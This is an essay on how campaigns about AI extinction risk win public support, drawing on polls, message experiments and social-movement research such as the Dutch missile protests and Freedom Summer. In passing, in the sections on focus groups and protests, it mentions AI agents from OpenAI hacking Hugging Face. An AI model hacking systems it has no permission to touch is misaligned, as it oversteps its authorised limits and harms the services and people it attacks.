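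Differences in trust could also explain why educated people disagree more about a risk. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a scientist warns them about it. One thinks the scientist would be nine times as likely to give the warning if the danger were real, so by the ordinary rules of probability her estimate should rise to 69%. The other thinks the scientist would give the warning either way and stays at 20%. After a second, independent warning, the first person is at 95% and the other is still at 20%. Both have reasoned correctly and neither was protecting a group, yet the gap grew as they heard more. Educated people have usually heard more, so surveys would find more disagreement among them.

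Stagnaro and colleagues checked part of this rival account by asking participants beforehand what they believed about the topic. People were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched those beliefs. Political identity still made a difference of about 8 points after the analysis accounted for prior beliefs, so those beliefs do not explain everything. The two explanations call for different approaches from campaigners. Someone who distrusts a source for good reasons may respond to a better source or a better track record, while someone who fears losing friends needs to see that people in their own group can accept the warning.

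### Telling people that experts agree

Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. The gateway belief model predicts that correcting this mistake makes people of any party more likely to accept that climate change is real and human-caused and to worry about it, which in turn raises support for action. If only distrust and party loyalty shaped people's views, telling them what most scientists think would do little or would drive sceptics further away. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the gateway model on 1,104 Americans and reported results that supported it.

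Kahan reanalysed their data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) and found that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The gateway researchers replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs and indirectly influenced support, and that a large replication supported these findings.

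Both sides could be right about support for action, because an indirect effect is the product of several links and can be small. If the message raises belief by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of belief goes with 0.2 points more support, then support rises by 0.4 points. A direct comparison of a few hundred people would almost certainly miss a change that size. But the researchers randomised only the message. The link from belief to support is a correlation between survey answers, and people who already favour climate policy may be more willing to believe in the problem. The indirect effect could therefore be smaller than it looks, or zero.

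Other experiments with consensus messages have had mixed results, according to Bayes and colleagues. In one, Republicans and Independents who did not believe in climate change said the message made them feel manipulated. Telling people that experts agree can probably correct what they think experts believe, and it may shift their own beliefs a little. It does little to change what they want governments to do, and these experiments did not measure political action.

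### What the view predicts for AI

An honest campaign cannot send an equivalent message about extinction from AI, because experts are divided. It can say that many prominent experts take the danger seriously, but listeners may then ask which experts they trust.

The view predicts that Democrats and Republicans will differ little in how much they worry about extinction from AI as long as party leaders say nothing about it or disagree within their own parties. In that case, well-informed members of the two parties should be no further apart than the rest. If leaders of both parties began to warn about extinction, concern should rise in both, and most among people who follow politics. If one party adopted the warning and the other mocked it, the well-informed should divide first, and people who ignore politics should follow slowly or not at all. A poll that compared only the party averages might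 not show the start of this split.

Both views are consistent with agreement between the parties while leaders are silent, so early polls can't show which is right. The views predict different things once leaders take sides. If well-informed people in both parties still worried more than less informed people in their own party, that would be strong evidence for the information view. If understanding went with more worry in one party and less in the other, that would be evidence for group loyalty or differences in trust. Researchers can begin testing this before a real split by showing people political statements about AI and randomly varying which party the statements come from.

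Kahan and colleagues advise communicators to recruit messengers from different cultural groups, so that accepting the science does not look like a defeat for any group. ControlAI's experience in Britain fits this advice, since MPs joined more readily once colleagues they trusted had done so. The advice is most useful early, because once a campaign becomes known as one party's cause, each clear explanation may win over that party's voters and harden the other party's voters against it. Even a trusted messenger may persuade people without getting them to act. Neither cultural cognition nor Zaller's account implies that a voter who adopts her party's position on AI will spend time acting on it.

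## The view that nearby harms move people and extinction does not

On the nearby harms view, extinction makes a poor political cause because people can trust the messenger, believe the warning and still worry more about the rent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that shows this pattern. Of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2 percentage points of the 27 who did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, almost the same share as among voters in general.

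The poll is also some evidence against the nearby harms view. The 6% covers every worry about AI, including jobs and children, so nearby harms had not made AI a leading issue either. But some voters who feared for their jobs may have named the economy instead.

### Why extinction might leave people cold

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for leading with nearby harms. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI risk, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act, but that this makes them unusual.

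Proponents of this view think most people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, from social psychology, such reminders make people cling to their existing outlook and play down or reject the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention and then put them off.

People also misjudge exponential growth. A quantity that starts at one and doubles every four months reaches 512 in three years. Someone who sees it go from one to two in the first four months, and expects it to keep adding one every four months, will predict ten. This makes stories in which AI speeds up its own development feel far-fetched. Finally, people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

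Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they infer all this from research on other subjects. Poor intuition about exponential growth also counts against their advice, because people who underestimate how fast AI is improving will also underestimate the threat to their jobs.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the claim about personal connection, though not on AI risk. They built a system that helped people write a story about their own lives after an event they had never experienced, such as a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two experiments. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.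 So a story can make a distant danger feel closer without reliably changing what people want done.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Center for AI Safety's statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that people are more interested in a death they can imagine in their own family than in an abstract danger, but a search is a sign of curiosity and takes almost no effort.

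### The message test

In October 2025, the same researchers surveyed 1,063 American adults online to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message's score, which the researchers treat as its potential to mobilise, depends on how often people picked it as most compelling rather than least compelling. A score near zero means they picked it as each about equally often.

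| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women; people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
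| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web summary, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". This is a slight overstatement, given the youngest group's results, but the theme came last or second-last in most groups.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the overall order. The wording of individual messages is a bigger worry, because each theme had only three. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A badly written message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

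The test recorded what people said would move them, but didn't require them to sign or send anything. It also compared the 18 messages only with one another, so one would still have won even if none would get anyone to write a letter. Even the winner may be weak, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

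People may still care about existential risk despite its low score. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differ, but extinction seems to rank low mainly when people must choose between worries, as they must when they vote.

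Comparing average responses can also miss the few people who become very committed. Suppose a message about jobs gets 3% of listeners to sign a petition, while a message about extinction puts most listeners off but gets one in a thousand to spend their evenings campaigning for a year. The jobs message would score far higher on average, though a campaign might need the committed volunteers more than the signatures. John Sherman, a television producer who knew nothing about AI, became interested in the subject through a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public.

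### The people most likely to respond

To find an audience, Trippenbach and colleagues used Seismic's survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements, and a statistical procedure put people with similar answers together, forming twenty groups. The researchers recommend aiming these messages at two groups that worry about AI and often take part in politics.

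"Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI heavily and are more likely than average to protest. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The roughly 31 million "World Guardians" are more affluent, somewhat older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about AI in warfare and politics. 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

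The World Guardians don't fit the theory well. They feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, yet they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They seem to act on dangers that are not close to them, as do some people who reject the extinction warning. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement said other priorities were more important, and they were especially likely to mention climate change, a global problem.

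### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, a view called the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such warnings fearmongering and told people to stop talking about doomsday. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar argued that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers.

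Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this view in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group read nothing, and each of the other groups read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger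 third experiment found no such drop.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They considered ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing. This supports the claim that nearby harms concern people more. But they rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of present harms. Someone who had pictured the end of humanity could hardly give it that rating, so probably many participants were rating something vaguer, or the scale was too limited to show the difference.

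The experiments also count against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with extinction, because a few headlines changed how people rated the risk. But survey participants have agreed to read what they are shown, so we can't tell from such experiments how many people would have scrolled past the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition signing, but their article concentrates on how people judged the risks.

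In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments studied readers of headlines, who don't set budgets, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly questions the claim that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment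 and the worry about extinction.

### Fear and hope

Campaigners who talk about extinction still have to choose a tone. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from danger to hope.

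The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. That article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss reminders of death, though readers did find the frightening article less credible.

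All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that hope works better than fear. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation could work. If so, a campaign can use both fear and hope by describing a serious danger together with a remedy that people believe in.

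Readers of either the fearful or the hopeful article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. Roniger did not check whether they did. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger says the limitations make it hard to give solid recommendations.

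### When something has already gone wrong

Dividing harms into distant and nearby leaves out those that have already happened, but not in the listener's own life. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI. In July, the script moved from present problems to catastrophic risk and relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

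This is weak evidence, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and does not say how many people took part. But the hack had not affected these people's jobs or families, which suggests that a warning may need a real example more than a personal one. Engagious did not try the reverse order, so it is unclear whether the present problems had to come first.

The incident may also have helped a warning to spread. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could end humanity, and his post reached more people than earlier warnings had. Fortune (2026) suggests that the hack had given people a tangible example and that worry about jobs and data centres had made them more willing to listen. Both explanations could be true, and one popular post is not enough evidence to distinguish between them.

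In the first round of focus groups, people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign may therefore have little reason to mention extinction if it only needs people to support such measures. If it also needs them to defend the measures against a well-funded industry, it may need to give them a stronger motive.

### What a movement about jobs would win

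Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about nearby harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. People outraged by suicides linked to chatbots might demand safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could reduce the danger from more powerful systems. They admit that such a campaign might achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots.

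Jobs, the theme that scored highest, may be the hardest to connect to extinction. An AI that does what its owner wants can still replace the owner's staff, and making it more reliable may make it a better replacement. Workers who fear this could reasonably ask for retraining, unemployment pay or a tax on automation, and get all three without anyone testing whether an AI would resist human control. A halt to AI development would serve both these workers and people worried about extinction, but it is much harder to win.

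The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, opposes a mass movement on AI safety because he expects that a movement that tried to address everyone's concerns would drop extinction, the concern he thinks should be central. He adds that the causes that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, do not always make good policy. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organise will shape the laws. He thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and children will draw people whom talk of extinction would not. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, which fits his view, though it is only one event.

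Others defend leading with extinction because it is candid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners notice a speaker's confidence or shame, and are more likely to take speakers seriously if they treat the danger as obvious and serious than if they seem embarrassed by it. ControlAI's success in Britain with a statement that names extinction gives this some support. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book addresses the same question in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* and lists endorsements from prominent readers, though such a list omits anyone who gave up on the book. One endorser, the retired general Jack Shanahan, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but allows that this may be a failure of imagination.

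Candour could also matter because people recruited over their jobs may feel used if they later learn that the campaign's organisers mainly fear extinction. Opponents could easily find this out, because campaigners discuss the strategy in public. But a campaign can start with jobs without hiding anything. Sherman, for example, says openly that extinction is his main concern and that he takes "side roads" to reach it.

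Researchers could test much of this by randomly assigning people a message about extinction, jobs or children, or a neutral text, and then counting who signed a real petition, wrote to a representative or came to a meeting. They would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% signing after one message and 7% after another. Counting again after six months would show whether the extinction message attracts fewer people who stay involved longer.

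To test Leicht's worry, the researchers could ask the recruits to choose between two real campaigns, one for help with lost jobs and one for limits on the most powerful systems. If people who had joined over jobs rarely chose the second, recruiting people over nearby harms would be a poor way to get protection against extinction. To test the claim about candour, the researchers could tell a random half of the recruits what the organisers fear most and compare how many in each half stayed.

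## The view that organisation, more than understanding, produces action

A person can understand the case that AI threatens humanity, hear it from someone they trust, care more about it than about paying the rent, and still have a reason to do nothing. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits reach everyone, including people who did nothing to bring them about. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) gives the examples of a law against discrimination and measures against pollution. People who consider only what they personally gain and lose by acting will leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Protection from extinction is an extreme case, because it would cover everyone alive.

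On the organisation view, people overcome this problem through groups, partly because a group makes it seem likely that others will act too.

### What one person's effort is worth

In an invented example, there is a 10% risk that AI will kill everyone. If that would otherwise happen, one woman's year of campaigning has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing it. She values her own life at $10 million, so the protection her work gives her own life is worth 0.1 × 1/100,000,000 × $10,000,000, or one cent. But if she counts the lives of all of the roughly 8 billion people alive equally, she saves an expected 0.1 × 1/100,000,000 × 8,000,000,000, or eight, lives.

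The second figure matters even if she cares much less about strangers than about herself. If she cares about a stranger a thousandth as much as about herself, a year of campaigning is worth about $80,000 to her, which is more than many people earn in a year, and if she cares a millionth as much, it is worth $80. On these numbers, free riding makes sense only for people who care very little about strangers. Yet most people who believe in the risk do far less than campaign for a year. Some of them may care that little, but others have probably never done a calculation like this, or think their effort has no chance of mattering.

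That last belief is about efficacy, and campaigners can raise it further than they can raise belief in the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can come to think it at most ten times as likely, but her estimate of what she can achieve could easily rise a hundredfold if she stopped writing letters alone and joined a group that was close to winning a vote.

But the result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 100 million chance, which nobody knows how to measure. At 1 in 100 billion, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8 to 0.008. Campaigns can also backfire, for instance by slowing careful companies more than careless ones. If her chance of causing the catastrophe were nine-tenths as large as her chance of preventing it, the expected number would fall from 8 to 0.8.

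Her chance also depends on what other people do. A government may ignore a thousand letters and respond to ten thousand, so one more letter nearly always changes nothing but very occasionally decides the outcome. In Olson's model, someone who expects a big crowd can stay at home and leave the work to others. Klandermans emphasises the opposite effect, in which people who expect a small crowd stay at home because they think the event is pointless, and so keep the crowd small.

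Olson thought groups could solve the problem with rewards that only participants receive. The farm workers' leader Cesar Chavez set up a credit union and a consumer cooperative that drew workers into his movement, according to *Micromobilization*, a university teaching chapter on how people join movements. The chapter adds that such material rewards usually matter less than the company of other members and the satisfaction of doing what one thinks is right. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out a more basic problem with Olson's solution, which is that somebody has to pay for the rewards, and raising the money creates the same free-rider problem.

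Olson's theory explains inaction much better than action. Klandermans reports a common criticism that it treats people as if they decided alone, with nobody to consult or hold them to a promise. He also notes that long-term activists know they are giving everyone else a free ride, but carry on because they care a lot and think nobody else will do the work.

### From opposing missiles to marching against them

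In 1983, the Dutch peace movement held a large demonstration against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and his colleague Dirk Oegema used it to study where a movement loses people between sympathy and action. In their 1987 paper, they distinguish four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, be the target of a recruitment attempt, want to take part, and overcome obstacles such as illness or work.

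*Micromobilization* reports that 74% of the people sampled opposed the missiles and 4% joined the demonstration. If everyone who marched opposed the missiles, about one opponent in nineteen took part. Turnout can be this low even if no single step towards taking part is very hard, because the shares of people who complete each step multiply.

These figures suggest that more persuasion would have added little. If the movement had won over the remaining 26% of the population, and they had marched at the same rate as the others, turnout would have risen from 4% to 5.4%. Turnout would have doubled if one sympathiser in nine had marched instead of one in nineteen. That may have been very hard to achieve, since 4% is already unusually high. Klandermans cites surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which only 6–7% of people had attended any lawful demonstration in the previous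 year.

The opponents who marched had been in contact with the movement, knew others who intended to go and thought that going would have some effect. They expected to push their government to do more against the nuclear arms race, but not to stop the missiles. So a movement may not need to promise victory if it can offer a smaller goal that seems achievable. Friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who intended to go more than peace organisations did. None of the four steps requires being able to explain why the missiles were dangerous.

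Some people who intend to act never do, even when the action is only signing a petition. Oegema and Klandermans (1994) followed people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2% of them had changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest still wanted to sign but never did. Only about 70% of those who had said they would sign did so (0.818 × 0.852 = 0.697). Those who changed their minds tended to lack support from people around them, and those who still wanted to sign but didn't tended not to know anyone who had signed. Both groups were also less committed to the campaign, so attitudes mattered as well as social ties.

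In March 1979, a reactor failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and more than 150,000 people temporarily left the area. Some residents then formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part in the group's activities, and they asked the other 87% why they had not. The table combines the reasons those residents gave, as *Micromobilization* lists them.

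| Reason for not taking part | Share of those who did not |
|---|---|
| Had not heard of the group, or had never received an invitation | 34% |
| Family, personal or money worries | 25% |
| Disliked joining groups, or disliked this group's methods | 15% |
| Felt powerless, or thought others could do it | 10% |
| Did not think the problem serious, or found it too technical | 6% |
| Social pressure and other reasons | 10% |

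These answers support the organisation view. A third of the sympathisers had not come into contact with the group, while only 6% doubted the danger or found it hard to follow. The largest single reason, given by 26%, was not knowing that the group existed, which is a lack of information about where to go rather than about radiation. Only 5% gave Olson's reason, that others could do the work, but people may be reluctant to admit to that, and "family worries" is a more respectable excuse. The residents had also just lived through an accident nearby, so few of them may have doubted the danger.

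### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and some applicants never went. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the application forms and compared 720 people who went with 241 who did not.

Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other participants. They were not noticeably more committed to the project than those who stayed home, according to a passage from McAdam's book quoted in *Activism and social linkages* (2017). McAdam concluded that attitudes incline people to act and social ties enable them to do so.

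One explanation is that friends notice who fails to turn up. A student who has told three friends that she will be on the bus has to explain herself if she isn't, unlike a student who applied alone. *Micromobilization* reports that approval and disapproval from friends seem to matter more than the news they pass on about events. This social pressure does not always require an organisation. McAdam also studied recruitment at Berkeley and at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. On campuses with a strong tradition of activism, such as Berkeley, students heard about the project and got encouragement from the activists around them, and recruitment depended less on formal organisations.

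Free time mattered too. Only 22% of the volunteers had full-time jobs, and most of these were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married and 2% had children. A movement could explain its case perfectly to working parents and still get few of them to give up a summer.

Educated people are more likely to take part in social movements. *Micromobilization* suggests that this is probably because their social networks connect them with movements, rather than because education changes how they think. If people who understand the argument about AI are more likely to act on it, their social networks could be the reason too.

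### Joining first and believing later

Ziad Munson, a sociologist at Lehigh University, went further and argued that many activists act before they believe (Lehigh University, *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*). He took the life histories of 82 activists in the American anti-abortion movement, a cause that seems to depend on conviction more than most. *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of Munson's book, reports that only 13% were "self starters" who had joined because of their own strong views. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab, 23% favoured abortion rights when they attended their first event, and another 20% were undecided.

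People who went to a protest for a cause they didn't support had usually been asked by someone they knew. Commonweal's review of the same book says that recruits were typically at a turning point in their lives, and that people with strong views but settled families, jobs and churches rarely became active. Once involved, recruits learned the movement's arguments from other members.

*Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women activists, only eight of whom had become involved on their own initiative. Friends or acquaintances had recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends three, and other relatives ten. Many of the women attributed their activism to a change in their beliefs, but for most of them this change came after they had met people in the movement. Activists who say they acted because of an argument may therefore be sincere but mistaken. This is a problem for campaigns against extinction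 risk, whose members often explain their own activism this way.

Kristin Luker found the reverse in the same movement when she interviewed activists on both sides of the abortion debate some twenty years before Munson's book. Opponents of abortion had more often sought out the movement themselves, while supporters of abortion rights had more often joined because someone asked them. Luker may have interviewed an earlier generation, who had few activists around to recruit them, while Munson's interviewees could join existing groups. If that is right, arguments may matter most at the start of a movement, and personal invitations later.

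Munson's method also has limits, because people remember their past opinions badly and those who enjoy describing a conversion may exaggerate how much their views changed. More importantly, 57% of his activists already opposed abortion at their first event. If 40% of people where they lived opposed it at the time, then opponents were about twice as likely as everyone else to become activists (57/40 compared with 43/60). Belief could therefore have mattered even though many recruits did not yet oppose abortion.

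This kind of recruitment works whether or not a cause's claims are true, so a large turnout shows that a group is good at recruiting but is no evidence that the danger is real.

### Injustice, efficacy and identity

Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues (2008) combined the results of many studies of collective action. They found that people participated more if they had a sense of injustice, believed their group could succeed, or identified with the group, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report in *The social psychology of protest* (2013). Feeling angry or indignant that one's group gets less than it deserves mattered more than judging that it does. People also participated more if they saw their group as in a political struggle.

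The risk of extinction fits this pattern badly. It threatens everyone, so there is no obvious group to identify with, and an accident that nobody intends may not seem unjust. Campaigners can answer that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives without permission, which gives listeners someone to be angry with. Slogans about a "race" partly serve the same purpose.

Anger and fear may also have opposite effects on participation. In a study of migrants, Klandermans and colleagues found that those who thought they could change things felt more anger and less fear, and that anger encouraged participation while fear discouraged it. In Roniger's experiment, the most frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a pause in AI development. These findings are compatible if fear makes people want protection but does not make them think they can get it. A campaign that judged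 its messages only by policy support could then choose one that discourages participation. This is only a possibility, because the migrants' fears were not about AI.

Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans point out that most of the evidence is correlational. People who feel able to change things may join groups, or joining may give them that feeling. Some activists keep going although they expect to fail, which is hard to explain if efficacy always comes first. In one study of protesters over time, pride after a success made them feel more capable and so encouraged further action, while anger after a failure encouraged it directly. A group may therefore have to get people to act before they believe acting is worthwhile. *Micromobilization* notes that people usually begin with something easy, such as attending a meeting, and take greater risks later.

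### Protests against the AI race

AI protest groups are small but have grown. In May 2024, PauseAI held protests in more than a dozen cities, across thirteen countries by Gordon's count in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). About 20 people came to the London protest, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. In February 2026, a march past the offices of AI companies drew about 300 people at its peak, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. It was Britain's largest AI protest up to that time, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

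A separate group, Stop the AI Race, brought more than 200 people to a march in San Francisco in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. PauseAI's British branch led a march to Downing Street on 21 November. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the turnout only as "hundreds", so it is unclear whether the march was larger than February's.

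Between the two London marches, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, company heads called for slower development, and warnings of extinction reached far more people than before. If a lack of information were the main thing holding people back, one might expect thousands to have come to the second march. Perhaps many people became more worried but had never heard of the march, or had heard of it but knew nobody who was going.

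The Dutch figures show how far AI groups are from mass mobilisation. If only one in ten of London's roughly nine million residents takes the risk of extinction seriously, and 500 people marched in November, then about one sympathiser in 1,800 took part. In the Netherlands one in nineteen did, a rate almost a hundred times higher. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch movement had a specific government decision to oppose, and many more local groups and allies. It also does not show at which step sympathisers drop out. A survey could ask worried Londoners whether they had heard about the march, whether they had wanted to go and what had stopped them.

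Organisers can recruit through existing organisations or build new networks. The bus boycott that began in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 drew on Black churches. Ministers explained people's political duties from the pulpit, finance committees collected money for the movement and church meetings became mass meetings. National civil rights organisations had until then lacked a mass base. Congregations could join as groups, so organisers did not have to find sympathisers one at a time. Churches also backed the American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s.

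Klandermans thinks that borrowing a network is easier than building one but warns that allies may use a campaign for their own ends. PauseAI, for example, organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group with a co-founder from the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI, and those assemblies might not choose a pause. Speakers and marchers talked about jobs, art and democracy as well as safety, and one musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. The alliance probably made the crowd bigger, but everyone in it can't be assumed to support PauseAI's main demand.

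Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three marchers from November, all of whom were there because of the risk of extinction. One of them, Chris, could outline the argument about a superintelligence without human values, so at least some protesters understand what they are protesting about. But reporters tend to quote people who speak well, and three interviews cannot represent a march. To show whether understanding brought people there, even a proper survey of the crowd would have to ask each marcher who first invited them and when they learned the argument.

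### The letter from employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". This is what one would expect on the information view, because the signatories know more than almost anyone about what the systems can do. They signed even though doing so could have harmed their standing at work.

The organisation view explains the letter equally well. The employees work together, talk every day and can see which respected colleagues have signed. An engineer who would never go to a march alone can add her name after half her team has signed. The group loyalty and trust view also fits, since the warning comes from colleagues rather than from outsiders who dislike the industry.

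Employees also have more influence than most people, because their companies need them. If an employee's effort had a one in a million chance of averting the catastrophe in the earlier example, the expected number of lives saved would be 800 instead of 8. An employee who knew no more than an ordinary voter would still have had a better reason to sign.

The list of names alone cannot separate these explanations, but the times of the signatures might help. If many teams had no signatures for days and then several within an hour, colleagues were probably influencing one another, although friends who already agreed might also have signed together. Organisers of a future letter could learn more by randomly choosing which employees receive the invitation from a teammate and which receive the same text from a stranger. The information view predicts little difference between the two groups' signing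 rates, and the organisation view predicts a large one.

### Do organisers need people who already agree?

Organisers still need somebody to make the case first, because otherwise they have nobody to organise. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans call winning people over to a cause "consensus mobilization" and getting them to act "action mobilization", and note that the first determines how many people the second can draw on. The Dutch movement could bring out 4% of the population partly because 74% already opposed the missiles.

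The Freedom Summer study is not an answer to the objection, because it included only people who had applied to go to Mississippi. It left out students who opposed civil rights or had no interest in them. If McAdam had compared the volunteers with a random sample of students, he would surely have found stronger conviction among the volunteers. His result shows that friendships matter among people who are already committed, but it shows little about how they became committed.

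Munson's recruits without firm views are the best evidence for this view, but they joined groups that committed people had founded and kept going. Reading an argument can help create such founders. The television producer John Sherman became concerned about AI risk through an article, and now runs an organisation that others can join. An argument that moves only one reader in ten thousand to act may still produce organisers, even if nearly everyone who follows them joins because a friend asked.

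How much more explaining a movement needs to do therefore depends on how many people already agree with it. Suppose one sympathiser in a hundred will come to a group's meetings if invited. In a town of 10,000 where 74% sympathise, the group can get 74 people to come, so its time is better spent on invitations than on lectures. If 2% sympathise, it will get two people, so it will have to persuade more of the town before it concentrates on invitations.

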